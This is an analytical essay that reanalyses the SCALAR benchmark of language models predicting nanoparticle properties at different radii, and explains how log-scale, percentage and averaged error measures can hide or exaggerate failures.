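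On the logarithmic scale of *SCALAR*, the growth in the low model's error on large particles adds 1.43 points, though the absolute errors alone might suggest that the model breaks down on them. A model with a constant relative error in volume would score about 0.19 points worse on the out-of-distribution spheres just because they have 55% more volume on average.

Mean relative error, by contrast, is dominated by the smallest particle, which accounts for about nine tenths of the constant model's average of 257%. A model that answered zero to every question would score better, at 100%. If the constant model always answered with the true volume at 10 Å instead, its mean relative error would fall to 61%, but its MAE would rise from 36,303 to 46,077 Å³.

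Percentage error can favor models that underestimate. When the true value and the estimate are both positive, an underestimate is always off by less than 100%, but an overestimate can be off by any percentage. *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (Morley, Brito and Welling, 2018) compares a model that predicts half the true value with one that predicts 1.75 times the true value. The first has the smaller percentage error, 50% against 75%, even though it is off by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 1.75.

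Mean percentage error can also hide a failure on the largest item. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) gives an example with six areas of different sizes, in which the mean percentage error improves slightly even though accuracy in the largest area gets much worse. The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first. On one kind of data in *Foundation or Formula*, repeating the value from the previous season did best on percentage error, while AutoARIMA, a standard statistical method, did best on a scaled error.

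For a test of size, the useful comparison is whether the error grows faster than the quantity itself:

$$g = \frac{\text{MAE}(R_2)/\text{MAE}(R_1)}{y(R_2)/y(R_1)}$$

If g is 1, the model's relative error is unchanged. If g is above 1, its error has grown by a larger factor than the quantity it predicts. For bulk density, which doesn't change with size, g is the ratio of the absolute errors. Both the low model and the noisy model have g = 1 for volume between 10 and 30 Å.

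The constant model has g = 0.10, which looks like a tenfold improvement, because its one answer has a smaller relative error at 30 Å than at 10 Å. Between 20 and 30 Å, its g is infinite because its error at 20 Å is zero. Comparing two sizes can therefore misleadingly suggest either improvement or deterioration. The examiner also needs the departure from the cube law to notice that the model's answer does not depend on the radius.

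### Accuracy and consistency in real models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or layout. The task stays the same within a family, though the answer may change.

Each model attempted every question six times. If c of the six attempts are correct, single-try accuracy is c/6, and the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

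$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% but a pass⁴ of 33%. Multiplying the pass⁴ values of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers, four per question, are correct. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

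Part of that fall is arithmetic, as with the sets of variants in *ABench-Physics*. If every attempt had failed independently at the five models' average rate of about 3%, the models would have passed only about 60% of the families. They scored higher, which means their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model missed on all six attempts and half to questions it got right only some of the time. Only the second half is inconsistency across repeated attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times is perfectly consistent but scores zero on pass⁴, so the measure combines accuracy with consistency.

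Comparing one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort separates accuracy from consistency more clearly. With either high or low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts. The chance of getting it right all four times was 97.5% with high effort and 90.7% with low effort. With less reasoning, the model could solve almost the same range of questions but did so less consistently.

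The percentages themselves don't apply to particles or frames, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design that is closer to a test of size. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must give the number of sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is always M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Four variants use different numbers, none above 7. The researchers gave each model each variant at least 30 times with each of several instructions, some of which told the model to think carefully.

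GPT-4 was right about 48% of the time on average, but its accuracy was close to 100% when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and close to 0% when she had four sisters and one brother. With 60 trials per variant, this difference is too large to be due to chance. Unlike the noisy model, GPT-4 was consistent on both variants, though consistently wrong on one of them. On variants with low scores, the models' most common answer was usually M, so a majority vote would have been wrong too.

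Nezhurina and colleagues also kept the sentence about Alice's family and asked easier questions, such as how many siblings she has. The large differences between variants mostly disappeared, so the models could evidently read the numbers, add them and handle basic family relations. It is less clear what caused the differences on the original question, because some variants change both the numbers and whether brothers or sisters are mentioned first. The researchers name the small variety of variants as a key limitation.

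Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought by default, did better on average, but most of their scores still varied strongly between variants. On six variants of a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored 0.3%, although it scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. The scores of o3-mini and o1-preview varied only weakly on some versions, but on a harder version about circles of colleagues, o1-preview was right less than 60% of the time on one variant and more than 80% on another. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do on the same puzzles.

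The numbers in these variants are all small and ordinary, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain the differences. A gap in results between particles of 27 and 29 Å could likewise be ordinary variation between two equally hard questions. To attribute the gap to size, an examiner would need to test several radii on each side of the limit, with several variants at each radius, and find a gap larger than the usual variation among the variants.

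## Ten language models on nanoparticles of different radii

Polat and colleagues posted *SCALAR* on 29 January 2026, and no second version, published reply or rerun with newer models seems to have followed. They argue that when a particle's radius is outside the training range, a language model's answers contradict each other and break physical limits much more often, while accuracy falls only a little. Their tables don't support this. Most scores differ between radii inside and outside the range by about as much as the difference in particle volume alone would produce, and the best evidence of a real decline comes from a multiple-choice task.

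### Materials, models and tasks

The crystals in *SCALAR* are candidates for storing hydrogen. They include 41 elements, but 55% of their atoms are hydrogen. Polat and colleagues cut nanoparticles with whole-number radii from 10 to 30 Å out of each crystal and add rotated copies, for a total of about 100,000 structures.

The language models answered questions about only a small part of the dataset. In the first task, every published percentage of unreadable answers is a multiple of 1/273, so each model apparently received 273 questions. The percentages for the multiple-choice task are consistent with 910 questions for each number of candidates.

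The ten models come from nine companies. Most were small or inexpensive when the paper came out, as names like Mini, Flash, Nano and Haiku suggest, and Claude 3 Haiku was almost two years old by then. Only DeepSeek v3.2 and LLaMA 4 Maverick are large. None of the ten was trained on the benchmark's particles, so the "training range" is not a range they were trained on.

In the first task, a model reads a crystal's CIF and predicts the density, volume and nearest-neighbour distance of a particle cut from it. The model answers each question five times. The second task is the same except that the prompt also asks for a chain of thought based on physics. The third is the reverse task described earlier, a multiple-choice test with three or five candidate crystals.

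### Zero-shot results

The error and spread scores are logarithms, so a score of 3 stands for about 1,000, and the underlying value doubles with each rise of 0.3. The arrows in the table point from results for the in-distribution (ID) radii, between 13 and 27 Å, to results for the out-of-distribution (OOD) radii of 10, 11, 29 and 30 Å. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Model | Error | Spread over repeats | Hallucination | Trend reasoning |
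|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.853 → 3.085 | 1.229 → 2.759 | 0.135 → 0.166 | 0.282 → 0.279 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.983 → 3.197 | 2.240 → 2.627 | 0.206 → 0.230 | 0.279 → 0.277 |
| o3-mini | 3.077 → 3.195 | 2.840 → 3.032 | 0.392 → 0.406 | 0.279 → 0.277 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.535 → 3.725 | 2.716 → 2.906 | 0.153 → 0.161 | 0.250 → 0.256 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.056 → 4.253 | 3.826 → 4.036 | 0.652 → 0.647 | 0.221 → 0.228 |
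| Seed 1.6 Flash | 4.174 → 4.367 | 3.878 → 4.068 | 0.714 → 0.716 | 0.212 → 0.219 |
| Ministral 14B | 4.249 → 4.448 | 2.653 → 2.832 | 0.738 → 0.738 | 0.176 → 0.182 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 4.252 → 4.447 | 2.700 → 2.888 | 0.722 → 0.691 | 0.167 → 0.180 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.318 → 4.511 | 1.443 → 1.617 | 0.763 → 0.747 | 0.170 → 0.177 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 5.000 → 5.000 | 3.904 → 4.095 | 0.494 → 0.493 | 0.224 → 0.200 |

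Error depends far more on the model than on the radii. On the ID radii, the average error is about 710 for GPT-5 Mini and 20,800 for Claude 3 Haiku, a factor of 29, while most models' errors are only about 1.6 times as large on the OOD radii as on the ID radii. Polat and colleagues warn that good performance inside the range doesn't reliably carry over to the outside. But the models rank almost the same by error in both groups, with only two pairs of nearly tied models swapping places. Nemotron's score is the maximum on the scale. Most answers from both Nemotron and Grok were unreadable, so their scores are based on few cases.

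The table supports the paper's more general point that accuracy and consistency are different. Claude 3 Haiku's answers to the same ID question typically differ by only about 27, but they miss the true value by 20,800 on average. Seed 1.6 Flash has a somewhat smaller average error, about 14,900, but its repeated answers vary by about 7,500.

### How much of the gap comes from volume

Because absolute error grows with volume, some gap is to be expected. Let $\overline V$ be the average true volume in a group of questions, and let e be the average absolute error divided by $\overline V$. If volume errors dominate the score, the gap between the two groups is

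$$\text{gap} = \log_{10}\frac{e_{\text{OOD}}\,\overline V_{\text{OOD}}}{e_{\text{ID}}\,\overline V_{\text{ID}}} = \log_{10}\frac{e_{\text{OOD}}}{e_{\text{ID}}} + \log_{10}\frac{\overline V_{\text{OOD}}}{\overline V_{\text{ID}}}$$

A sphere's volume is proportional to R³, which averages 8,665 over the six ID radii and 13,430 over the four OOD radii. A constant relative error would therefore produce a gap of log₁₀(13,430/8,665), or 0.19. For convex hulls, the expected gap is 0.20 if the space between hull and sphere narrows evenly from about 0.8 Å at the smallest radius to 0.5 Å at the largest, as the corrected averages in *SCALAR* suggest.

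Six of the ten models have accuracy gaps between 0.190 and 0.199. Grok's is 0.214 and GPT-5 Mini's is 0.232, which would mean their relative errors grew by about 6% and 10%. The gap for o3-mini is only 0.118, so its relative error apparently shrank by about 15%. Nemotron has no gap because both its scores are at the ceiling.

This calculation is valid only if errors in volume make up most of the error score, every radius has equal weight, and the researchers took the logarithm after averaging. The first assumption is fairly safe, because errors in volume are numerically much larger than errors in density or distance.

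The expected gap depends much more on the other two assumptions. If the questions included twice as many particles of 10 and 11 Å as of 29 and 30 Å, the expected gap would be only 0.03, and with the opposite weighting it would be 0.31. Taking the logarithm of each error before averaging would reverse the sign. The OOD radii are slightly smaller on a logarithmic scale, so a model with constant relative error would then score 0.08 better outside the range. The published gaps fit equal weights and a logarithm of the average. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it uses the same gaps to check the assumptions and to draw the conclusion. But if the assumptions were wrong, six models from six companies would all need to have changed by the same amount for some other reason, which seems unlikely.

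The spread over repeated answers also grows with volume, so the same arithmetic applies to it. Eight of the ten models have a consistency gap between 0.17 and 0.21. So for most models the "sharp" loss of consistency is the same size as the "modest" loss of accuracy, and volume can account for both. The exceptions are GPT-5 Mini and Grok. Grok's gap is 0.387, but it is based on few readable answers.

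The hallucination score, which volume can't explain in this way, barely changes. It rises for five models, falls for four and stays the same for Ministral. The largest rise is 0.031, again for GPT-5 Mini. With one or three examples in the prompt, no model's score rises by more than 0.020.

The units of this score are unclear. Polat and colleagues describe it as a rate and apply the same logarithm to it as to the other scores. A rate cannot exceed 1, so the score should be at most 0.301, but seven models exceed that on the ID radii. The column may instead contain shares without the logarithm, or logarithms of something that can exceed 1, such as the number of broken limits per question. If the scores are shares, GPT-5 Mini goes from 13.5% to 16.6%, a noticeable relative increase, and Claude 3 Haiku from 76% to 75%. The scores do not rise sharply across the ten models under either reading.

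A model can have a gap of 0.19 without understanding how volume grows. For example, a model that confused the particle with the unit cell and always answered about 70 Å³ would have an error of almost 100% at every radius and a gap of about 0.19. A gap of 0.19 is still evidence against the constant model described earlier, which always gives the volume of a 20 Å sphere and would have a gap of 0.37.

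The gap is also a poor measure of error on small particles. The two largest OOD radii make up 96% of the OOD group's total volume, so doubling a model's relative error at 10 and 11 Å would raise the gap by only 0.02.

o3-mini's unusually small gap might mean that it often answers with the formula for a sphere. The sphere is larger than the hull by a thin shell. If the shell's thickness stays about the same as the radius grows, the shell's volume grows with the square of the radius instead of the cube, and the expected gap would be 0.09. The raw answers would show whether o3-mini uses this formula.

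### The jump in GPT-5 Mini's spread

Among the models with mostly readable answers, only GPT-5 Mini becomes far less consistent outside the training range. Its zero-shot spread rises from 1.229 to 2.759, or from about 16 to 573 before the logarithm. The larger volumes explain only a factor of 1.55 of this 36-fold increase.

The jump is much smaller with examples in the prompt. The spread goes from 2.540 to 2.636 with one example and from 2.365 to 2.566 with three. The examples lower the OOD spread only from 573 to 431 and then 367, whereas a single example raises the ID spread from 16 to 346. GPT-5 Mini's consistency on the ID radii without examples is therefore the odd result, and its behaviour outside the range looks ordinary by comparison.

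The reason for the jump is unclear. GPT-5 Mini may have used the same method every time for the ID particles, though there is no obvious reason for it to do so at 27 Å but not at 29 Å. A few outliers could also produce most of the difference. If four answers to a question about a 30 Å particle agree and the fifth is off by 100,000 Å³, the standard deviation for that question is 40,000 Å³. Averaged over a hundred questions, this one error would add 400 Å³ to the spread. Publishing the spread for each question would show whether the jump comes from a few questions or from most of them.

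### Trend reasoning

Trend-reasoning scores are nearly equal inside and outside the range. Six models score slightly higher outside it and four slightly lower. The largest drop is Nemotron's, from 0.224 to 0.200.

A perfect score on this logarithmic scale is 0.301, and the best models score just below that. With one or three examples, GPT-5 Mini, o3-mini, Grok and Gemini all score between 0.277 and 0.286. Without the logarithm, GPT-5 Mini's zero-shot score of 0.282 becomes 0.91, and the lowest score in the table, LLaMA's 0.167, becomes 0.47. These figures include a penalty for errors in the size of the predicted changes, so the underlying correlations may be higher.

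The strongest models therefore put the changes in nearly the right order in both groups, which conflicts with the paper's claim that physical reasoning breaks down systematically. The weaker models have trouble with trends at every size.

The OOD version of this test is also rather easy. Between successive OOD radii, a sphere's volume grows by about 1,400 Å³ from 10 to 11 Å, by 96,600 Å³ from 11 to 29 Å and by 10,900 Å³ from 29 to 30 Å. Knowing that volume grows faster at larger radii is enough to put these changes in the right order. The largest change also spans the whole training range, so predicting it barely tests extrapolation.

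### Examples and chain of thought

Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowers the error of nine of the ten models on both the ID and OOD radii. The exception is Grok, which gave almost no readable answers with three examples. Adding one example helps less reliably, raising the error of five models on the ID radii and of four on the OOD radii. The table gives the OOD scores with zero, one and three examples.

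| Model | Error, 0 / 1 / 3 examples | Spread, 0 / 1 / 3 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.085 / 2.909 / 2.842 | 2.759 / 2.636 / 2.566 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.197 / 3.010 / 3.320 | 2.627 / 0.688 / not reported |
| o3-mini | 3.195 / 3.374 / 2.957 | 3.032 / 3.378 / 2.818 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.725 / 2.911 / 2.789 | 2.906 / 2.362 / 1.952 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.253 / 4.294 / 4.171 | 4.036 / 4.083 / 4.062 |
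| Seed 1.6 Flash | 4.367 / 4.408 / 4.333 | 4.068 / 3.843 / 3.988 |
| Ministral 14B | 4.448 / 4.541 / 4.418 | 2.832 / 4.060 / 4.086 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 4.447 / 4.392 / 4.258 | 2.888 / 4.014 / 3.754 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.511 / 3.791 / 4.077 | 1.617 / 1.968 / 3.129 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 5.000 / 4.165 / 4.246 | 4.095 / 4.169 / 4.005 |

Of the models that gave readable answers, Gemini improves the most. Its average OOD error falls from about 5,300 to 610, and its answers become more consistent. This may have little to do with physics, because an example shows what is meant by "volume", which could be the volume of the sphere, the hull or the unit cell. Polat and colleagues label the quantity "unit cell volume" in one of their figures. A model that already understood the geometry but had guessed the wrong definition would improve in the same way as one that learned how volume grows.

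Examples make some models much less consistent. Ministral's OOD spread grows about 18-fold with three examples, while its error barely changes. Claude 3 Haiku's spread grows even more, from 40 to about 1,300, but its error falls by almost two thirds. A larger spread isn't necessarily bad, because a model's answers will vary more when it starts calculating instead of repeating one wrong answer.

Claude 3 Haiku also has the strangest result in the table. With one example, its error is 4.531 on the ID radii and 3.791 on the OOD radii, so it is more than five times as accurate outside the range, and its hallucination score falls from 0.426 to 0.146. The example's radius, which isn't stated, might explain this, since a model that imitates the example will do well on particles of similar size. A few enormous answers on the ID radii could also explain it. With three examples, most of the reversal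 disappears.

The largest accuracy gap across all thirty combinations of model and number of examples is 0.232, for GPT-5 Mini zero-shot. With examples, several models' gaps fall below 0.19, and Gemini's is 0.14 with either one or three examples. Taken at face value, this means that relative error is smaller outside the range for these models.

Polat and colleagues compare prompts with and without chain of thought, using one or three examples, and conclude that it doesn't help in every case. With one example, chain of thought lowers errors and spread for most models but makes trend reasoning worse for some. With three examples, it lowers errors for all ten models but makes several much less consistent. Trend reasoning shows a net gain across models in both settings, though a better trend score often comes without any improvement in errors or consistency.

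The "errors" in this comparison may measure hallucination rather than numerical error. The paper's table of zero-shot and few-shot results lists errors separately from accuracy, and the error values closely follow the hallucination scores. GPT-5 Mini, for instance, has 0.107 for errors and 2.853 for accuracy. If the chain-of-thought figure uses the same measure, it shows that models broke fewer physical limits or contradicted themselves less, but not whether their predictions were closer to the true values.

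GPT-5 Mini and o3-mini reason through a problem before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to, so for these two models the comparison measures the effect of the prompt's wording more than the effect of additional reasoning.

### Choosing the right crystal

The multiple-choice task avoids most of the trouble with units because each choice is either right or wrong, so a large particle can't produce a larger error than a small one. The table shows the share of correct choices. Guessing would score 33% with three candidates and 20% with five.

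| Model | 3 candidates, ID → OOD | Change (points) | 5 candidates, ID → OOD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.8% → 79.3% | −1.5 | 75.3% → 66.4% | −8.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.6% → 67.8% | −4.8 | 62.2% → 57.3% | −4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 72.3% → 64.5% | −7.8 | 62.4% → 59.6% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 67.8% → 65.4% | −2.4 | 50.8% → 46.6% | −4.2 |
| o3-mini | 67.2% → 62.9% | −4.3 | 53.7% → 49.0% | −4.7 |
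| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 64.1% → 60.9% | −3.2 | 49.0% → 46.6% | −2.4 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 61.1% → 60.5% | −0.6 | 38.9% → 44.0% | +5.1 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 48.0% → 48.5% | +0.5 | 35.6% → 36.3% | +0.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 45.6% → 38.4% | −7.2 | 25.6% → 23.0% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.0% → 33.9% | +0.9 | 23.5% → 18.5% | −5.0 |

Eight of the ten models do worse outside the range with three candidates, and eight do worse with five. The average change is about −3 percentage points in both versions. This is the strongest evidence in *SCALAR* that the task gets harder outside the range, but the effect is small. With 910 questions, a single model's difference would commonly vary by about 3 points by chance, so most of the individual falls could be luck. If each model were equally likely to rise or fall, eight falls out of ten would happen about one time in twenty. But all ten models presumably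 answered the same questions, so a few hard ones in the OOD group could lower most of their scores together, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The results for Ministral and LLaMA are also less informative because most of their answers were unreadable.

Polat and colleagues also report accuracy by majority vote over repeated answers, which equals the ordinary accuracy in every row. Either each model answered each question only once in this task, or the two columns show the same calculation. Either way, the task has no real measure of consistency.

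The OOD radii may also be slightly harder because the particle's density can differ more from the crystal's bulk density. A natural way to solve the task is to work out each candidate's bulk density from its CIF and compare it with the particle's density. But if the particle's density is calculated from the hull, it exceeds the bulk value. With the same estimate of the hull as before, the excess averages about 16% over the OOD radii and 13% over the ID radii. A model that ignored this excess would confuse crystals of similar density most often at 10 and 11 Å. Separate results for the small and large OOD radii would show whether the fall in accuracy comes from the small ones.

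The distance between the chosen crystal and the right one measures how large a mistake is. A correct choice has a distance of zero, so dividing the average distance by the share of wrong choices gives the average size of a mistake. With five candidates on the ID radii, Grok makes fewer mistakes than Nemotron (25% against 38%), but its average mistake is almost four times as large (1.12 against 0.30). It is unclear how leaving the ID range affects the average distance. With three candidates, the distance grows for seven of the ten models, but with five candidates it grows for five and shrinks for five.

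A model might score well by favouring familiar compounds rather than using the physical properties. *MolP2SBench* (2026) tests for this in a related task, choosing a molecule from its properties. It compares how often models find the right molecule when the listed properties match it and when they don't. It also takes questions that a model answered correctly, replaces the properties with those of another candidate, and records whether the model switches. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found that they do use the properties. The properties that helped most were not always those whose replacement changed the most choices. *SCALAR* would benefit from the same control, with the candidates kept fixed and the particle's radius, volume and density changed together to see whether the model still picks the same crystal.

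### Newer models

The models in *SCALAR* are well behind the best of late 2026. One of the ten, Gemini 3 Flash, also appears in *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026), which ranks language models alongside force fields (programs that calculate the forces between atoms). On that study's main score, Gemini 3 Flash gets 0.32, Claude Opus 5 gets 0.61 and GPT-6 Astra gets 0.67. A model that scores so much higher would probably also make smaller errors in *SCALAR*, although the other test isn't about nanoparticles. The accuracy gap might not shrink, though, because it stays at 0.19 as long as a model's relative error is the same at every radius, however small that error is.

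In other tests, newer models did fail more often on larger structures. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models drawings of 300 molecules and asked for the position of every atom. The models could run code and inspect what they had built. GPT-6 Astra built 85% of the molecules correctly, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, built 26% correctly. The nine models' average success rate was 68.7% for molecules of 18 to 51 atoms and 42.8% for those of 108 to 202 atoms.

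A single misplaced atom can make a molecule wrong, so some decline in the success rate with size is inevitable. If every atom were equally likely to be misplaced, a success rate of 68.7% at about 35 atoms would fall to roughly 19% at 155 atoms, the middle of the largest group. The actual decline is much smaller, though partly because the rates are averaged over models of very different ability.

The large molecules also tend to differ chemically from the small ones. Xu and colleagues took 171 of the 300 molecules from research papers. Most of these contain a metal, and on average they are larger than the rest. The models built 51% of them correctly, compared with about 70% of the others. The researchers say their set is too small to separate the effect of size from that of chemistry.

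Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of size more cleanly in *AtomWorld*. They took one crystal, a compound of bismuth, oxygen and fluorine with 12 atoms in its unit cell, and repeated the cell to make files of 24, 48, 96, 144 and 216 atoms. Three models, including the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, had to insert a hydrogen atom halfway between the same two numbered atoms each time and return the whole file. They ran the test ten times at each size. The success rate fell as the files grew, more slowly for the larger Qwen3 model, and all three models failed every time at 216 atoms.

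The geometry of this task is as simple with 216 atoms as with 12, but the model has to read and write about 18 times as many lines of coordinates. In a similar test, Qwen3 32B succeeded 96% of the time when the two atoms were listed first in the file and 80% when they were listed last. In *SCALAR*, by contrast, a larger particle doesn't lengthen the prompt, which may be why going from 27 to 29 Å has so little effect. For the same reason, *SCALAR* provides little evidence about tasks in which a larger structure takes more text to describe.

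Of the twelve models Lv and colleagues tested in their main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 performed best. But all twelve succeeded less than 12% of the time when they had to rotate a group of atoms, even in crystals of 10 to 100 atoms. Difficult geometry can therefore cause a model to fail on structures much smaller than those where size itself causes failure.

### Limitations the researchers acknowledge

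Polat and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The hallucination and consistency scores overlap, and all the properties come from classical geometry, so the benchmark has no questions about quantities that depend on quantum mechanics, such as how a particle absorbs light. A good score also wouldn't show that a model can help discover useful materials.

They are also unsure whether their conclusions hold for materials without hydrogen. Hydrogen is the lightest element and makes up more than half of the atoms in the collection, so it adds many atoms to a particle but little mass. A model that estimated density by counting atoms and assuming a typical mass for each would do unusually badly on these hydrogen-rich crystals.

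Chain of thought can also disturb the format of the answers, so when a score improves, it is hard to tell whether the model understood the physics better or only produced a different set of readable answers.

The researchers also concede that the logarithm hides the absolute size of errors. A reader can reverse the logarithm for a single score, as in the examples above, but the result combines the errors for density, volume and distance. To tell how wrong a model is about, say, the density of a 10 Å particle, a reader would need the separate errors for each property and radius.

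## How averages hide failures at particular sizes and in particular materials

An average can stay the same while a model gets much worse at one size or on one crystal. Polat and colleagues argue that this happens in *SCALAR*, where errors for some crystals change sharply outside the training range although overall accuracy falls only a little. Whatever their results show, an average can hide a systematic failure in at least four ways, all of which can affect tests of size.

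### Many easy cases and a few hard ones

Suppose a model answers 900 questions about particles of ordinary size and 100 about very large ones. It gets 855 of the ordinary ones right but only 20 of the large ones. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, although it answers 80% of the questions about large particles incorrectly.

Medical researchers call a version of this problem *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for data containing unrecognised groups of cases that can affect a program's performance. One program that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays scored 0.87, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. It scored 0.94 on patients with a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, but only 0.77 on untreated patients,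 whose lives are at risk. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients already in treatment.

A common remedy is to report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) is an early paper on training models to improve it. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) shows that ordinary training can leave a very large gap between average and worst-group accuracy on two standard image collections, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces.

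| Collection | Average weighted by group size | Average with equal groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 81.2% | 44.9% |

Giving every group equal weight helps when the groups differ greatly in size. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a collection of fake and real news whose largest topic has 2,615 items and whose smallest has 236. But equal weights wouldn't help in the invented example if the 1,000 questions covered ten radii with 100 questions each. The average would still be 87.5%, because the failure affects only one radius in ten.

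Worst-group accuracy also depends on the mix of cases within the group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one existing method lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy when that mix changed in the smallest group. A model could likewise do well on 30 Å particles of simple cubic crystals but badly on 30 Å particles of layered crystals.

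In a test of size, the examiner can sort particles into groups because they know the radius and crystal of each particle they carve. The medical images in *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lack the information needed to sort them this way.

### Errors that cancel

Hull-based density exceeds the bulk value by about 29% at 10 Å but only 5% at 30 Å. A model that always added 15% to the bulk density would underestimate the small particle's density by 11% and overestimate the large one's by 10%. Because the errors nearly cancel, its average signed error would be less than 1%.

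Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, and *SCALAR* does this for its accuracy score. But changes in absolute error can still cancel. Suppose the error for one crystal rises from 10% inside the training range to 40% outside it, while the error for another falls from 40% to 10%. The average error is 25% both inside and outside the range, so the test shows no gap.

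### Both ends of the range in one figure

If a model's relative error is 15% inside the training range, 5% below it and 25% above it, the average error outside the range is also 15%, so the model shows no gap. *SCALAR* combines results for 10 and 11 Å with those for 29 and 30 Å in this way, and the large particles account for nearly all of the combined absolute error.

RADII, the benchmark for programs that generate atomic structures, counts radii of 6, 7, 29 and 30 Å as out-of-distribution (OOD), so its OOD average hides the difference between small and large structures. Polat and colleagues measure error as the typical distance between where a program puts an atom and where it belongs. For the larger version they trained of one such program, MatterGen, the error averages 17.63 Å over the in-distribution (ID) radii and 19.81 Å over the OOD radii, an increase of 12%. But at 30 Å alone it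 is 33.19 Å, 88% above the ID average. The errors grow almost in proportion to the radius, so those at 6 and 7 Å must average about 7 Å, some 60% below the ID average.

A ratio close to 1 is not a sign of success. Scattering the atoms at random inside the sphere would give a typical error of about 1.1 times the radius, or 12.0 Å for an 11 Å particle and 32.9 Å for a 30 Å one. MatterGen's errors at those radii are 12.05 and 33.19 Å, so it seems to place atoms no better than chance at any size.

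### Unreadable answers

Suppose a model receives 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. It gives readable answers to all the easy questions and gets 54 right, but it gives readable answers to only five of the hard ones and gets two right. An examiner who drops the unreadable answers will report an accuracy of 86% (56 out of 65), although the model's accuracy over all 100 questions is 56%.

Unreadable answers are probably more common on hard questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a simple text search failed to find the answer in a model's output. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the search failed 5% of the time on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 32% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. For Apertus 70B, the rates were 0.1% and 21%.

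A similar problem arises when a program is allowed to skip cases it is unsure about. Stanford AI Lab researchers found that skipping reliably raises average accuracy on the cases the program answers, but that accuracy in some groups may not improve and can even fall.

In *SCALAR*, 94% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers were unreadable when the prompt included one example, and 89% of Nemotron 3 Nano's were unreadable when it included none. If each model received 273 questions, that leaves 16 readable answers for Grok and 30 for Nemotron. On those 16, Grok has the best hallucination and consistency scores of all ten models. With three examples, it also has the best trend-reasoning score, based on about 10 questions.

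Both models gave readable answers to almost every question in the multiple-choice task with three candidates, so they can write the required format. A length limit may have cut off their reasoning in the first task before they reached an answer. If so, the missing questions would be those with the longest calculations, and the remaining ones would be unusually easy.

The multiple-choice task allows a more exact estimate of how much the dropped answers matter, because each one would have been either right or wrong. The table gives accuracy with three candidates, assuming the same number of questions at each of the ten test radii.

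| Model | Unreadable | Accuracy on readable answers | If all unreadable were wrong | If all unreadable were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 29% | 67% | 47% | 77% |
| o3-mini | 0.3% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 90% | 61% | 6% | 96% |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 10% | 48% | 43% | 54% |
| Ministral 14B | 74% | 43% | 11% | 85% |

DeepSeek ranks just above o3-mini when only readable answers are scored, but far below it when unreadable answers count as wrong. LLaMA's score of 61% is nearly twice what guessing would score, but a user would have received a right answer only 6% of the time.

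Outside the training range, LLaMA's average distance from the right crystal is 0.093, the lowest of the ten models. Its published accuracies match 33 right answers out of 54 inside the range and 23 out of 38 outside it. If those counts are right, 0.093 is an average over 38 answers, 15 of which were wrong.

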